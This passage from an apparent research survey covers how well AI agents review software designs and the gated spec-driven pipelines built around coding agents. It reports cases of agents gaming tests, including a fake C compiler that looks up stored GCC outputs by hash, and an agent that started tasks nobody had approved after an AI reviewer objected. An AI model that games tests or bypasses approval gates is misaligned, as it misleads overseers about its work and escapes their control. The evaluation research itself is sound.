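Three models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) each compare the agent's findings with every criterion three times. Each of the nine verdicts is 1 if the findings meet the criterion, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The median is the score for that criterion, so an agent gains or loses a point only if at least five verdicts agree. Opus lost a point on the Kubernetes proposal because it proposed making the list of groups unchangeable, but the experts had decided that group sizes could change.

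A finding that matches nothing in the discussion receives no credit or penalty, because it may be a good point that the experts never raised. The penalty for contradictions is meant to stop agents from making as many guesses as they can.

Some flaws matter more than others, so the criteria form a tree, sorted by topic, in which every branch and every criterion has a weight from 1 to 3. The branch for the Kubernetes timeout has four criteria, with weights of 2, 2, 2 and 3. Opus met one of those with weight 2 and the one with weight 3, so it scored

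(2 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 2 × 0 + 3 × 1) / (2 + 2 + 2 + 3) = 5/9, or about 0.56.

Repeating the weighted averaging up to the top of the tree gives Opus a score of 0.525 for the whole proposal. An agent's final score is its average over the 58 proposals, and a score of 1 would mean it matched the experts on everything.

### What the agents found and missed

Hamblin and colleagues tested 23 agents, counting each effort setting of a model as a separate agent. Opus 5.5 at maximum effort scored highest, at 0.447. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.420, and GPT-6 Astra's best score was 0.304. All 23 agents failed to meet the same 35.6% of the criteria.

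The overall score combines finding flaws with fixing them. Opus scored 0.489 for finding flaws and 0.393 for fixing them. Even when agents found a flaw, they met only 47% of the criteria for fixing it. A gate depends mostly on finding flaws, since somebody else can work out the fix. The best agent matched about half of what the experts had found.

Agents did best on local engineering questions. Opus found 65.0% of the flaws in backward compatibility (whether existing programs will keep working after the change). Agents were also relatively good at spotting interface problems and statements in the draft that were ambiguous or inconsistent with something else. They were worst at noticing omissions, which made up 58.0% of the flaws. On average, they found only 22.8% of these omissions.

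The agents were worst at finding flaws in a proposal's scope, rationale and high-level decisions, catching 11.1% of them on average. Some of the 23 agents used weak models, but the same agents caught about 29% of flaws of all kinds on average. In the Kubernetes discussion, for example, reviewers asked what built-in gang scheduling would add to existing tools such as Kueue and Volcano. To ask that, a reviewer has to doubt that the feature is worth building, and an agent that checks the draft line by line may never question that.

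The agents' misses also overlap heavily. If the 23 agents had missed criteria independently, at roughly the rates their scores imply, about 0.2% of the criteria would have been missed by all of them. The actual figure was 35.6%. Some of the overlap comes from testing the same models at several settings, but agents from five companies also missed the same criteria.

Coding agents do far better when someone else has already settled the design. On SWE-bench Verified, they fix reported problems in existing projects, and tests check whether the fixes work. The top score rose from 79.2% in December 2025 to 97% by September 2026. That benchmark excludes tasks with vague descriptions, which are part of what *SLR-Eval* tests.

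The size of the gap between the two scores is not meaningful, because they are on different scales and measure different tasks. One measures passing a set of tests, and the other measures reproducing a long list of points from a debate. Still, the contrast shows that a high coding score is poor evidence that a model can review a design. Most published coding scores have this limitation, because 24 of the 26 public coding benchmarks that developers reported with 39 recent model releases specify the required behaviour in advance.

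### What more effort buys

Higher effort settings let a model reason for longer before it answers. They helped some models much more than others:

| Model | Effort | Score | Cost per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 0.235 | $0.32 |
| | High | 0.274 | $0.47 |
| | Extra high | 0.355 | $1.51 |
| | Maximum | 0.447 | $4.89 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 0.247 | $1.04 |
| | High | 0.273 | $1.83 |
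| | Extra high | 0.304 | $2.55 |
| | Maximum | 0.297 | $3.76 |
| Grok 4.6 | Medium | 0.254 | $1.27 |
| | High | 0.223 | $1.52 |

Opus scored 63% higher at maximum effort than at high effort, but was about ten times as expensive. Grok got worse with more effort, partly because it contradicted the experts more often. At high effort it contradicted them 2.1 times per proposal, compared with 1.2 times for Opus at maximum effort.

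An agent's score had little to do with how many tokens (pieces of text) it processed or how many tool calls it made. Agents used 36% to 65% of their tool calls to look at code, and only 6% to 16% to look at past proposals and discussions, where projects record their conventions and the ideas they have rejected. Hamblin and colleagues suggest that spending more time on this history might help, but they have not tested this.

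Five dollars is very little to spend on a design that may lead to tens of thousands of lines of code. The time people spend reading the findings matters more, and it depends on how many findings are wrong.

### Why 0.447 is hard to interpret

The benchmark does not measure false alarms. Fable 5.1, for example, submitted about 21 findings per proposal and met 0.59 criteria per finding. One finding often meets several criteria, since it includes both a flaw and a fix, so probably more than half of Fable's findings matched nothing the experts had said. Those unmatched findings could be valuable or a waste of time. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of 20 research papers on computer architecture, and suggests that many of the AI's extra comments may have been valid concerns that the human reviewers had not written down. Someone would have to judge the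 unmatched findings one by one to know whether the same is true of design proposals.

All 58 proposals also had flaws, and the agents never had to decide whether a design was ready. An agent that produces 20 criticisms of every draft cannot serve as a gate by itself, because no draft would pass unless someone decided which criticisms should stop the work.

A fix that contradicts the experts may still be sound. For example, making the list of groups unchangeable might have been a reasonable restriction for an experimental release, even though the Kubernetes reviewers chose otherwise. The scores for fixes therefore depend partly on how well an agent predicts a project's preferences.

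Hamblin and colleagues conclude that there is a large gap between agents and human experts. The agents fall well short of the whole discussion, but each agent read one draft alone, while the discussion involved 15 people on average, who could also read the author's replies and later versions. The typical proposal has about 28 criteria, or roughly two per reviewer. One maintainer might well score below 0.447, but nobody has tested this. A project would probably lose a lot by replacing its public review with one agent, but a small team whose designs get a quick look from one colleague might gain from using one.

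The model judges were also stricter than people. Two human graders checked a sample of 852 decisions and agreed with the panel about as often as they agreed with each other. But the panel gave credit for 22.4% of the criteria in the sample, compared with 27.7% and 32.3% for the two people. If the same ratios held for the best agent, its score would be about 0.55 or 0.64 instead of 0.447, which would still leave many flaws unfound. Opus was both a judge and the best agent, but it cast only three of the nine verdicts and needed another model's support to award itself a point.

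### Other tests of requirements and design review

Research on this question is recent. *Software Architecture Meets LLMs* (2025), a literature review, found no articles that used language models to evaluate the quality of a software architecture (the main parts of a system and how they fit together). Later studies mostly match the findings of *SLR-Eval* on what AI reviewers miss, though their main figures differ widely.

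In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) did measure false alarms. Experts checked 13 requirements for a robot arm on the International Space Station against a list of quality criteria. This gave 117 separate items to judge, and the experts marked about 30 as flawed. Claude Opus 4.7 then reviewed the requirements 100 times. In the median run it found 33% of the flaws and wrongly flagged 11% of the sound items. Because there were almost three times as many sound items as flawed ones, a typical run had about ten correct flags and ten wrong ones. GPT-5 found more flaws, 47%, but wrongly flagged 24% of the sound items.

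The false-alarm rate also depended on the quality of the requirements. Students with no training in the subject wrote a second set of 20 requirements in a 20-minute exercise. On that set, GPT-5 found 61% of the flaws and wrongly flagged only about 3% of the sound items. If this holds more widely, an AI reviewer's flags become less reliable as the drafts improve. But both sets are small, and the models received only a short description of each project, with no code or design history.

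Across 100 runs, Opus 4.7 identified none of the requirements that the experts considered unnecessary. It also missed about nine in ten of the requirements that misrepresented the need behind them. This fits the low scores for scope and rationale in *SLR-Eval*, because in both cases the reviewer has to judge whether something belongs in the design.

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, found a similar weakness in reviews of instruction files, which tell coding agents how to behave in a project. Like specifications, these files are ordinary text that an agent will follow, and no test can show that a new rule is sensible. Three AI reviewers with access to the whole project found only 1.3% to 3.9% of the concerns that people had raised. They missed factual errors, outdated rules and unnecessary rules, and tended to comment on surface structure.

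That result is much worse than the scores in *SLR-Eval*, and the set-up may explain part of the difference. Yang and colleagues used each product's ordinary code-review command instead of asking for every flaw in a document. Most instruction-file changes also come with other files that take up some of the reviewer's attention. Although the researchers say that missing context cannot explain the misses, they turned off web access to prevent cheating. One of their examples of a bad rule required agents to use a version of the Go language that did not exist yet, which is hard to check offline.

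Some results are more favorable to AI reviewers. Kakran, Miryala and Vaidyanathan (2026), in *Agents as Architecture Evaluators*, had teams of agents repeat 39 published evaluations of software architectures. The agents listed more risks than the human teams had, took between two and seven minutes on average, and in one case raised an important concern that the original evaluators had missed. However, the agents mixed trivial risks with critical ones, and two of the researchers rated the completeness of their reports at only 3.2 to 3.9 out of 5. The agents also worked from summaries in which people had already collected the relevant facts. *Supporting architecture evaluation for ATAM scenarios with LLMs* (2025) also reports that Microsoft Copilot listed more risks and trade-offs than students did, but it left checking their accuracy for later work, so the longer lists may not be better.

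AI reviewers are more reliable when they can compare one text with another. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) asked small open models whether the code of 109 projects followed 980 written design decisions. In a sample that people checked, the best models were right more than 90% of the time. They did well when a decision was explicit and visible in the code, and worse when it depended on how the team ran the software or on unwritten knowledge.

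Engineers at Fujitsu expected this split. In *Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models*, Fukuda, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025) sorted design review into 11 kinds of check before running any experiments. They judged general-purpose models suitable for checking ambiguity and consistency, but left feasibility to people with specialist knowledge. An AI reviewer in a pipeline is therefore a reasonable choice for checking a plan against an approved specification. It is much harder for the reviewer to judge whether the specification describes the right thing to build, and a mistake there affects every later stage.

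A person who reviews a design with an AI's help may do no better than one working alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 34 students looked for faulty wording and contradictions in requirements for two video games, once with ChatGPT and once without. With ChatGPT, their accuracy was about 8% lower on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms, and they saved no significant time. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, and experienced engineers with current models might do better than these students, who used models from May 2025. The students who started with ChatGPT also improved less between the two sessions, by about 7% compared with 12% for the others. If the same happens at work, a team that relies on AI to review its specifications could become less able to notice what the AI missed.

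## Checking the specification and plan before code is written

The agents in *SLR-Eval* rarely questioned whether a proposal was worth building. Other faults in a specification or plan are much easier to find. For example, a plan may tell the agent to edit a file that does not exist or use a library that is not installed. A quick search of the project would reveal either mistake before any code depends on it.

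*Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) describes a pipeline that compares each document with the existing project before the agent moves on. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (Chien-Tsun Chen and Yu Chin Cheng) describes a method that checks the form of the specification, then uses a large set of fixed rules to check the finished code against it.

### Probes before each stage, validators after it

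Taghavi and Bhavani use the four stages of GitHub's Spec Kit. An ordinary program moves the work from stage to stage. One agent acts as product manager and clarifies the request, and a developer agent writes the documents and the code. After each stage, a validator checks the result:

| Stage | What the developer agent writes | What the validator checks |
|---|---|---|
| Specify | Requirements and acceptance criteria | Does the document contradict itself or the project? |
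| Plan | A plan that names the files to change | Do those files exist, and are the libraries installed? |
| Tasks | A checklist | Are the tasks feasible and in a workable order? |
| Implement | The code | Do the project's tests and linters pass? |

Before each stage, a read-only probe searches the project's files and version history. For example, one test feature was to make Dexter, a TypeScript project, remember a user's session. A probe might find that Dexter already has a format for stored data. The specification can then require that format, so the agent does not add a new database. If the plan then refers to a storage file that does not exist, the validator should report the error at once.

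These checks are only partly deterministic. A search tool can confirm whether a file exists, but the probes and validators run on prompts, so a language model decides what to search for and could overlook a bad file name.

### A small gain in judged quality

Taghavi and Bhavani had an agent build 32 features in five open-source projects, each in four configurations, for a total of 128 runs. In two configurations the agent went straight to code, and in the other two it wrote the specification, plan and task list first. One configuration of each pair also had the probes and validators. MiniMax-M2.5 wrote all the code. Claude Opus 4.6 rated each result from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness, style and maintainability, and the score is the average of the four ratings.

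| Configuration | All | FastAPI | Airflow | Dexter | Plausible | Strapi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to code | 3.46 | 3.21 | 3.75 | 3.65 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Straight to code, with checks | 3.50 | 3.58 | 3.56 | 3.31 | 3.45 | 3.55 |
| Documents first | 3.51 | 3.10 | 3.35 | 3.90 | 3.48 | 3.61 |
| Documents first, with checks | 3.66 | 3.52 | 3.44 | 4.00 | 3.64 | 3.69 |

Writing the documents before the code raised the average from 3.46 to 3.51, and adding the checks raised it to 3.66. The second gain is statistically significant among the features that both versions completed. The checks also increased the mean time from 24.0 to 37.2 minutes. That comparison covers only 16 pairs of completed runs, half of the features.

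The scores support the checks more strongly than the documents. When the agent wrote documents, adding the checks raised the score in all five projects. The documents alone lowered the score in FastAPI and Airflow, and Airflow's best score came from going straight to code with no checks. The agent had up to 90 minutes when it wrote documents and only 40 when it did not, so the comparison between 3.46 and 3.51 is not quite fair.

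Taghavi and Bhavani also ran the documents-first pipeline with each kind of check alone. It scored 3.53 with only probes and 3.57 with only validators. Using both raised the score by 0.15 points, almost twice the sum of the separate gains. Perhaps a validator is more useful when the agent already has the facts it needs to fix the plan, but differences of a few hundredths of a point across 32 features could easily be noise.

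### Neither the tests nor human readers confirmed the gain

With every configuration, 99.7% to 100% of the projects' own tests passed, so the tests were of little use for comparing configurations. Existing tests mostly show whether a change has broken an old feature. They seldom cover features added later, so an agent could build the new feature badly and still pass.

That leaves the score from Opus as the main evidence, and model judges have biases. Taghavi and Bhavani also asked people to compare the finished code for six features in a blind test. People preferred the version without the extra checks 19 times and the version with them 8 times, and called it a tie 33 times. Six features are too few to show that the checks made the code worse. Still, more votes went against the model's verdict than for it, and the headline figure of 0.15 points doesn't include them.

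On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports and requests with tests to judge the answers, the checks raised the success rate from 56.5% to 58.2%, which is about five more problems solved. Those runs went straight to writing code, so they do not show whether checking a specification or plan helps.

A person was also supposed to approve each plan, but in the experiment the pipeline approved every plan automatically, so the results can't show what a person would have caught. Taghavi and Bhavani also don't report how many documents the validators rejected, or how many of those rejections were right, so readers can't calculate the rate of false passes or false alarms. Newer models probably invent fewer file names than MiniMax-M2.5, and if so, the same checks would catch fewer errors.

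Other evidence on writing specifications first is similarly modest. For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026), Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners and analysed Reddit discussions. Most interviewees said that specifications made agents more reliable, but they could not separate this effect from improvements in the models. One team on Reddit ran a comparison and found that working from specifications used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team could not prove that specifications had improved the code.

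*The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) reports that projects with better specifications tended to have fewer bugs per thousand lines of code. The correlation was weak (−0.18) and may exist because careful teams write both better specifications and better code.

### Holding the code to the specification

Chen and Cheng's pipeline builds a system for Scrum, a way of organising work into short periods called sprints. Each function of the system, such as creating a sprint, has its own specification files, which list the requirements, the data, the conditions the code must meet, and scenarios of the form "given this situation, when this happens, then expect that".

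The pipeline's 28 blocking gates are of five kinds:

| Kind of gate | Number | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Specification linter | 1 | The specification files, with 39 rules |
| Test gate | 1 | All generated tests, with two ways of storing data |
| Structural gates | 18 | The code and tests for one function against its specification |
| Closeout gates | 7 | The same kind of agreement across a whole part of the system |
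| Rule review | 1 | The code against 188 rules, mostly the team's conventions |

Only the linter can run before any code exists. It checks the format of the files and the links between them, so a scenario that cites a missing requirement would fail. The other gates make the specification enforceable later, which matters because an agent can write a good plan and then ignore it.

The structural gates form three families, called coverage, field and controller gates. Suppose the specification has a scenario in which the system must refuse to start a sprint that has already started. A coverage gate checks for a test that cites this scenario, expects a refusal and mentions the "started" state. It can't verify that the test checks what the scenario means. A mismatched number or date only triggers a warning, for example if a scenario gives a limit of five and its test uses six.

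A field gate traces one piece of data through the program. If the specification gives a sprint a goal, the goal must appear with the right name and type in the incoming request, the sprint object, the stored record and everywhere else it should. Chen and Cheng found a service that accepted an input field but never read it. Each file looked correct on its own, but the value the user entered was lost.

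Controller gates check the code that receives web requests, including how it reports errors. In one rebuild, the code for handling certain errors could never run, so users would have received a general server error instead of the specific errors the specification required.

The 188 rules are less about what the software should do than about how its code is written. One forbids code in the program's core from reading the computer's clock directly. The code must get the time from a separate component, so that a test can set the time and get the same result on every run.

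When code fails a gate, the agent receives the faulty code, the rule it broke and a pointer to the team's guidance. The agent repairs a batch of violations, and the pipeline reruns the earlier gates. If the number of violations does not fall for three rounds in a row, a person takes over. The agent cannot edit the gates' results, and the specification stays fixed until the repairs end.

The review by three models and an arbiter checks whether the code does what the specification intended, which the gates do not establish. Chen and Cheng keep the review out of the repair loop because its verdict on the same code can change, which would make it hard to tell whether a repair had helped. People consider its findings instead. The review was optional throughout the project and has little history, so there is no evaluation of how well it works.

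### What the 188-rule pipeline has shown so far

Chen and Cheng had Claude models rebuild the server side of the system from empty folders many times. In the most recent rebuild of each of its four parts, the code passed every blocking gate and about 1,300 generated tests. The agent keeps repairing the code until it passes or a person takes over, so this result is less impressive than it sounds, but it does show that the gates are not too strict or contradictory for the agent to satisfy.

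The log of the rule review recorded 216,148 violations between March and August 2026. Most were repeats of a violation that the agent had not yet fixed, and the total covered 1,748 distinct combinations of rule and file. Six of the eight rules broken in the most places concerned the team's own conventions for tests. The rules clearly stopped the agent from adopting common habits that the team did not want, but the log does not show how many faults they prevented from reaching users.

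Audits also found that some gates had passed only because the list of files they scanned had silently shrunk. Several gates now fail when they find nothing to scan, and the pipeline no longer accepts a rebuild if any blocking gate could not run. The gates did not cover mismatches between the web interface and the server, which came to use different field names and date formats. The tests on both sides still passed, and the problem appeared only when the whole system was run together.

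Chen and Cheng acknowledge the limits of their evidence. It comes from one project, whose Scrum expert was also the main author of its rules. They did not run the same work without the gates or measure how long the specifications took to write. The specifications run to about 40,000 lines for 24,000 lines of production code, though about half of the specification lines are formatting and repeated structure. Chen also founded a company that sells training in this style of development.

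### When everything agrees with a wrong specification

Code is consistent with a specification if it does what the specification says. The specification is sound if software that follows it would do what the user needs. Both pipelines check consistency, but code can pass that check perfectly even when the specification is unsound.

The login rate limiter, whose rule lets a stranger lock out any customer, has a specification of this kind. The checks would all work correctly without catching this flaw. The specification would pass the linter, and the plan would name real files and put the tasks in a sensible order. A coverage gate would find the test that expects a refusal on the sixth attempt, and the test would pass. Three models comparing the code with the specification should find that they match.

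The repair loop can make this worse. Chen and Cheng's pipeline treats the specification as correct during repairs, so if the agent wrote safer code that did not match it, the gates would reject that code until the agent built the lockout. The pipeline calls in a person after three rounds without progress, but that rule would not help here because the lockout is easy to build. Chen and Cheng accept this limit and leave people to judge whether a specification fits the real world.

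A failed consistency check also doesn't show whether the specification or the code is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a specification that ends a session after 30 minutes while the code ends it after 60. The agent may have ignored the specification, or someone may have changed the limit on purpose and forgotten to update the specification. If one agent wrote the specification, the code and the tests, it may have built the same misunderstanding into all three, and the check would then find no inconsistency.

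Mathematical proofs have the same limit, since they check only the properties someone has specified. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had agents write security software along with proofs that a program checked. In an implementation of SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent swapped two inputs to the calculation of the encryption keys. Every proof passed, because the proofs ruled out crashes and similar errors, and nobody had specified the order of the inputs. The connection seemed to open normally, and the fault appeared only when the program exchanged its first encrypted message with OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

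Another of Philipp's programs encoded messages correctly only for the smallest of several standard settings. It passed its proofs and matched the published test values for that setting, but it did not match the values for the larger settings. In both cases an independent reference exposed the mistake, but most new features have no such reference.

### Bringing the user's judgment into the gate

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues that only the user can say whether the specification for a new feature is correct. Its example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one user may want 1, 2, 3, 4, and another may want 1, 3, 4, with every repeated number gone. A specification could state either version precisely, and checking it against the code would not reveal that the user meant the other.

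Programs can still help find weak specifications. Lahiri calls a specification "sound" if it accepts every correct program, a narrower sense than the one above, and "complete" if it rejects the wrong ones. One specification, for finding the elements that two lists share, had been rated as strong by expert reviewers. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. An automatic check caught the gap by taking examples with known answers, changing the answers and testing whether the specification rejected the changed ones. The check requires somebody to supply the correct answers first.

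TiCoder, which Lahiri helped develop, gets some of those answers from the user. It generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs that make their outputs differ, and asks the user which output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, participants correctly judged 84% of AI-written code with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. The tasks were small benchmark problems, and a real feature would raise many more questions.

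Checking an agent's understanding before it writes code also looks worthwhile. *SWE-Clar* (2026) asked nine models what the client wanted for each of 512 requirements, then tested their code. When a model answered correctly, its code passed 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 34% to 68% when it answered incorrectly. The hardest requirements may cause both wrong answers and faulty code, so correcting the answer would not necessarily fix the code. Checking the answers also requires someone who knows what the client wanted.

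Most of the tool users Agarwal and colleagues interviewed read only parts of the specifications or left the review to other agents. Those who read them in full usually worked in organisations where product managers and senior engineers reviewed specifications together. In 266 active public projects, bots wrote 68.5% of the comments attached to lines of specifications, though people may have discussed the specifications elsewhere.

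A human decision also has little effect if the agent can bypass it. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) studies a pipeline in which nearly every gate was an instruction to the agent. While revising a technical book, the agent asked whether to replace a chapter's figures, took a vague reply as consent and added four tasks to the approved list. An AI reviewer objected that nobody had approved them. Within two minutes, the agent had edited the tasks and started them anyway. Its users later made it undo the work. A gate run by a separate program could have blocked the tasks until someone approved them.

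The same study shows that an AI reviewer's objections may be weak evidence about whether a document is sound. On first review, the reviewer reported a problem serious enough to block the work in 15 of 20 documents. Its most common complaints were technical claims without evidence and subjective acceptance criteria. Abdo and Brom did not check which complaints were right. All 20 documents came from projects to write books or research papers, so the figures may not apply to software.

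Agarwal and colleagues recommend that people write or approve the acceptance criteria even if agents produce everything else. For the rate limiter, a useful question would be whether a customer with the right password should get in after a stranger has made five wrong attempts on the account. Most people would say yes and see the fault immediately. A system like TiCoder might never show the user this question, because every candidate program that followed the specification would lock the customer out, and the system would find no difference between them to ask about.

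## Programs that pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones

Once people have approved a specification, tests are the pipeline's main check on whether the code follows it. The agent can usually run them as it works, which gives it many chances to fit its code to those particular tests.

Researchers measure this effect by splitting the tests into two sets. The agent can run the visible tests any number of times, but it never sees the held-out tests, which the researchers use only to judge the finished program. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents this way on 30 programming tasks. A database written by one agent passed every visible test but only about a third of the held-out ones.

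### Single features in one suite, combinations in the other

In each task, the agent must write a complete program, such as a spreadsheet engine, a web server or the kernel of an operating system. It receives a written specification, starter code with unfinished functions, and the visible tests. Each task has a reference solution that passes the visible and hidden tests, which shows that the task is possible. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 to 110,000 lines.

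Each visible test covers one feature, and the held-out tests combine those features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test does both in a single query. According to the specification, people will use the features together, so a program that follows it should pass both suites. Tasks average 59 visible tests and 93 held-out ones.

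The main measure is the difference between the two results:

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

A program that passes 95% of the visible tests and 80% of the held-out ones has a gap of 15 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues call this the "reward hacking gap", although the number does not show why the program failed held-out tests. A small gap also does not prove that a program is good, since one that fails every test has a gap of zero.

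The agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source OpenCode with models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax. In each of about 2,000 runs, a search program repeatedly prompted an agent for a new version of the code. The runs used three search methods. Linear always continues from the latest version. Autoresearch also works along a single line but keeps the version with the best visible score so far. AIDE can branch and usually builds on the most promising version it has found.

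### Larger programs, thinner tests

Nearly all the agents scored close to 100% on the visible tests, so those scores did not distinguish good programs from bad ones. Scores on the hidden tests varied much more. Models that did better on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, tended to have smaller gaps between their visible and hidden scores, but even the strongest models had a gap.

The gap also tended to grow with the size of the program. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. A gap of 100 points means that the program passed every visible test and no held-out test. But size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it is a poor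 guide to any single project.

Size may not be the real cause, either. The larger tasks have far fewer visible tests for their length:

| Length of reference solution | Average lines | Average visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 5,100 | 53 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13,800 | 66 | 4.8 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 45,600 | 54 | 1.2 |

Zhao and colleagues similarly explain the trend by saying that the number of ways features can interact grows much faster than the number of tests. A team that adds tests as its program grows might see a smaller increase in the gap. Some of the trend could also come from the difficulty of writing C, since seven of the nine smallest tasks are in Python and none of the largest are.

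Giving the agents more time did not close the typical gap, and the worst gaps often grew in the later steps of the search, as they had in the same team's earlier work on GPU kernels. An agent can fix a failing visible test by adding code for that one case, which raises the visible score without making the features work together better. The search method mattered less than the model, and no method was best for every agent. AIDE gave Codex its highest held-out score but gave OpenCode its largest gap.

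### A database whose features did not work together

The database that passed all its visible tests passed only 35% of the held-out ones. The task was to build a program that answers queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. A query like the following one lists every department with more than ten employees:

```sql
SELECT departments.name, COUNT(*)
FROM employees
JOIN departments ON employees.dept_id = departments.id
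GROUP BY departments.name
HAVING COUNT(*) > 10;
```

`JOIN` matches each employee to a department, `GROUP BY` groups the matched rows by department name, and `HAVING` keeps the groups with more than ten rows. Each step needs the result of the one before. For example, `GROUP BY` can use `departments.name` only because the join added that column, which was not in the `employees` table.

The agent had written separate code for each keyword, with no shared record of which columns existed. The `GROUP BY` code worked on a single table, which was all its visible tests required. After a join, it could not find the second table's columns, and the query failed.

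Such a program can fail even if every line looks correct, because it lacks a shared description of the data that every keyword can read and update. An agent that fixes one failing test at a time may never have a reason to build one. Zhao and colleagues call this failure "feature isolation" and describe it as the most common kind, though they do not consider it deliberate.

### The compiler that looked up its answers

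A second failure was much more blatant. The task was to build a compiler for the language C, and the visible tests were 46 small C programs. Codex wrote a "compiler" that worked like this:

1. While preparing it, the agent ran the test programs through GCC, a real compiler that was already on the machine, and recorded what each one printed.
2. It calculated a hash of each test program, which is a short code that changes if the text changes.
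3. It stored the hashes and the recorded outputs in a table of 2,900 lines.
4. When someone gave the "compiler" a program, it calculated the hash, looked it up and produced code that printed the stored output.

A compiler that looked programs up in a table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. It could not compile any program missing from the table.

The same run had already produced something better. At an earlier step the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, but AIDE compared the two versions only on the visible tests:

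| Version | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Table of stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

AIDE chose the table over a compiler that handled almost half of the unseen programs. A person who saw only the visible scores would probably have done the same. A pipeline that collects solutions from several agents and keeps the one that passes the most visible tests runs the same risk, even if only one agent cheats.

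A simple deterministic gate could have caught this trick by renaming a variable in each visible test and running the tests again. A real compiler would give the same results, but the renamed tests would have new hashes that matched none of the stored answers. Reading the code would also have worked, since a compiler with no parser is easy to spot. Neither check would have helped with the SQL database, which really did process its queries.

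### Showing the agent more tests

If agents fail on combinations of features because the visible tests don't cover them, the obvious remedy is to add tests that do. Zhao and colleagues tried this in two stages. They first added tests that combine features, then added more that were about as difficult as the held-out tests. They left the held-out tests unchanged.

On the SQL task, adding combinations reduced the gap from 35 points to 9. The 65-point gap on one database came from a single bad run. More tests increased the gap by 25 points on the C compiler task and made little difference on several others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that extra tests help when an agent can build the right design but has had no reason to, and can do harm when the combinations are hard and their requirements conflict.

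That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The SQL task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth nine points and a 26-point improvement is about three tests. The gap between visible and held-out scores could also shrink without the program improving, because the new visible tests are harder than the old ones and may lower the visible score. The held-out score is therefore a better measure for a team trying the same remedy.

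The team should also keep some tests of combined behaviors hidden. Once an agent learns which hidden test it failed and what the test expected, the test is no longer hidden and the team needs to replace it. The login rate limiter's tests check the lockout and its end separately, so a useful hidden test might lock the account, wait for the lockout to end, log in, and then enter another wrong password to check whether the count of failed attempts was reset to zero.

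### Claude's C compiler accepts invalid programs

Even a large set of visible tests can leave out a whole kind of behaviour. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in two weeks for almost $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel and programs such as PostgreSQL and Redis. It passes 99% of the GCC torture tests, a collection of more than 900 C programs that compiler developers use to find faults.

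Zhao and colleagues ran this compiler on their own C tests. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The agents they had run with AIDE on the same task had a median gap of 55 points.

The compiler failed about 50 of the 299 held-out tests. Almost all of these failures came from a group of 61 tests that contain invalid programs, which a C compiler should reject. One of them calls a function with too many values, as this program does:

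```c
int square(int n) { return n * n; }
int main() { return square(4, 5); }
```

In the test, Claude's compiler accepted a program that gives two numbers to `square`, a function that takes one. GCC reports an error for this kind of mistake. Claude's compiler also accepts a text value where a number should be, and two variables with the same name in the same scope. The torture tests did not reveal this because they check only that valid programs produce the right output. In an agent pipeline, the compiler is often the first deterministic gate, and this one would let through many of the mistakes it is meant to stop.

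The 83.3% figure is probably inflated, because 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from the torture suite, which Claude's agents had used while building the compiler. If the compiler passed all 150, it passed only 99 of the other 149, or about two-thirds.

Lattner (2026), who created the compiler project Clang, read the code and reached a harsher verdict in *The Claude C Compiler*. Lattner found several design choices that seemed intended to pass tests, and concluded that the compiler would not work well far beyond its test suite. This conclusion looks too pessimistic for valid programs, because Zhao and colleagues report that the compiler passed over 97% of those that combine features. Its main weakness in their tests was a requirement that nobody had previously tested.

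How much a person supervised the work is less clear. Zhao and colleagues describe continuous human supervision, whereas Carlini writes that the agents worked without active human intervention. He did put most of his effort into the tests and the system that ran them, adding tests when he noticed Claude making mistakes. When the compiler built the Linux kernel, he also compared it with GCC to find faults. The same comparison on deliberately broken programs would have exposed the problem quickly. Carlini warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done.

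### Working programs that attackers can exploit

Security depends on the same kind of behaviour, because a secure program has to refuse some input. In *When Talk Isn't Code*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models write four types of small network program: a resolver, which looks up the addresses of websites; a program that reassembles data arriving in pieces; one that forwards web requests; and a firewall. In the main versions of the experiment, the agents could run five to eight public tests and had up to three rounds to repair failures. The researchers then attacked the finished programs in an isolated environment.

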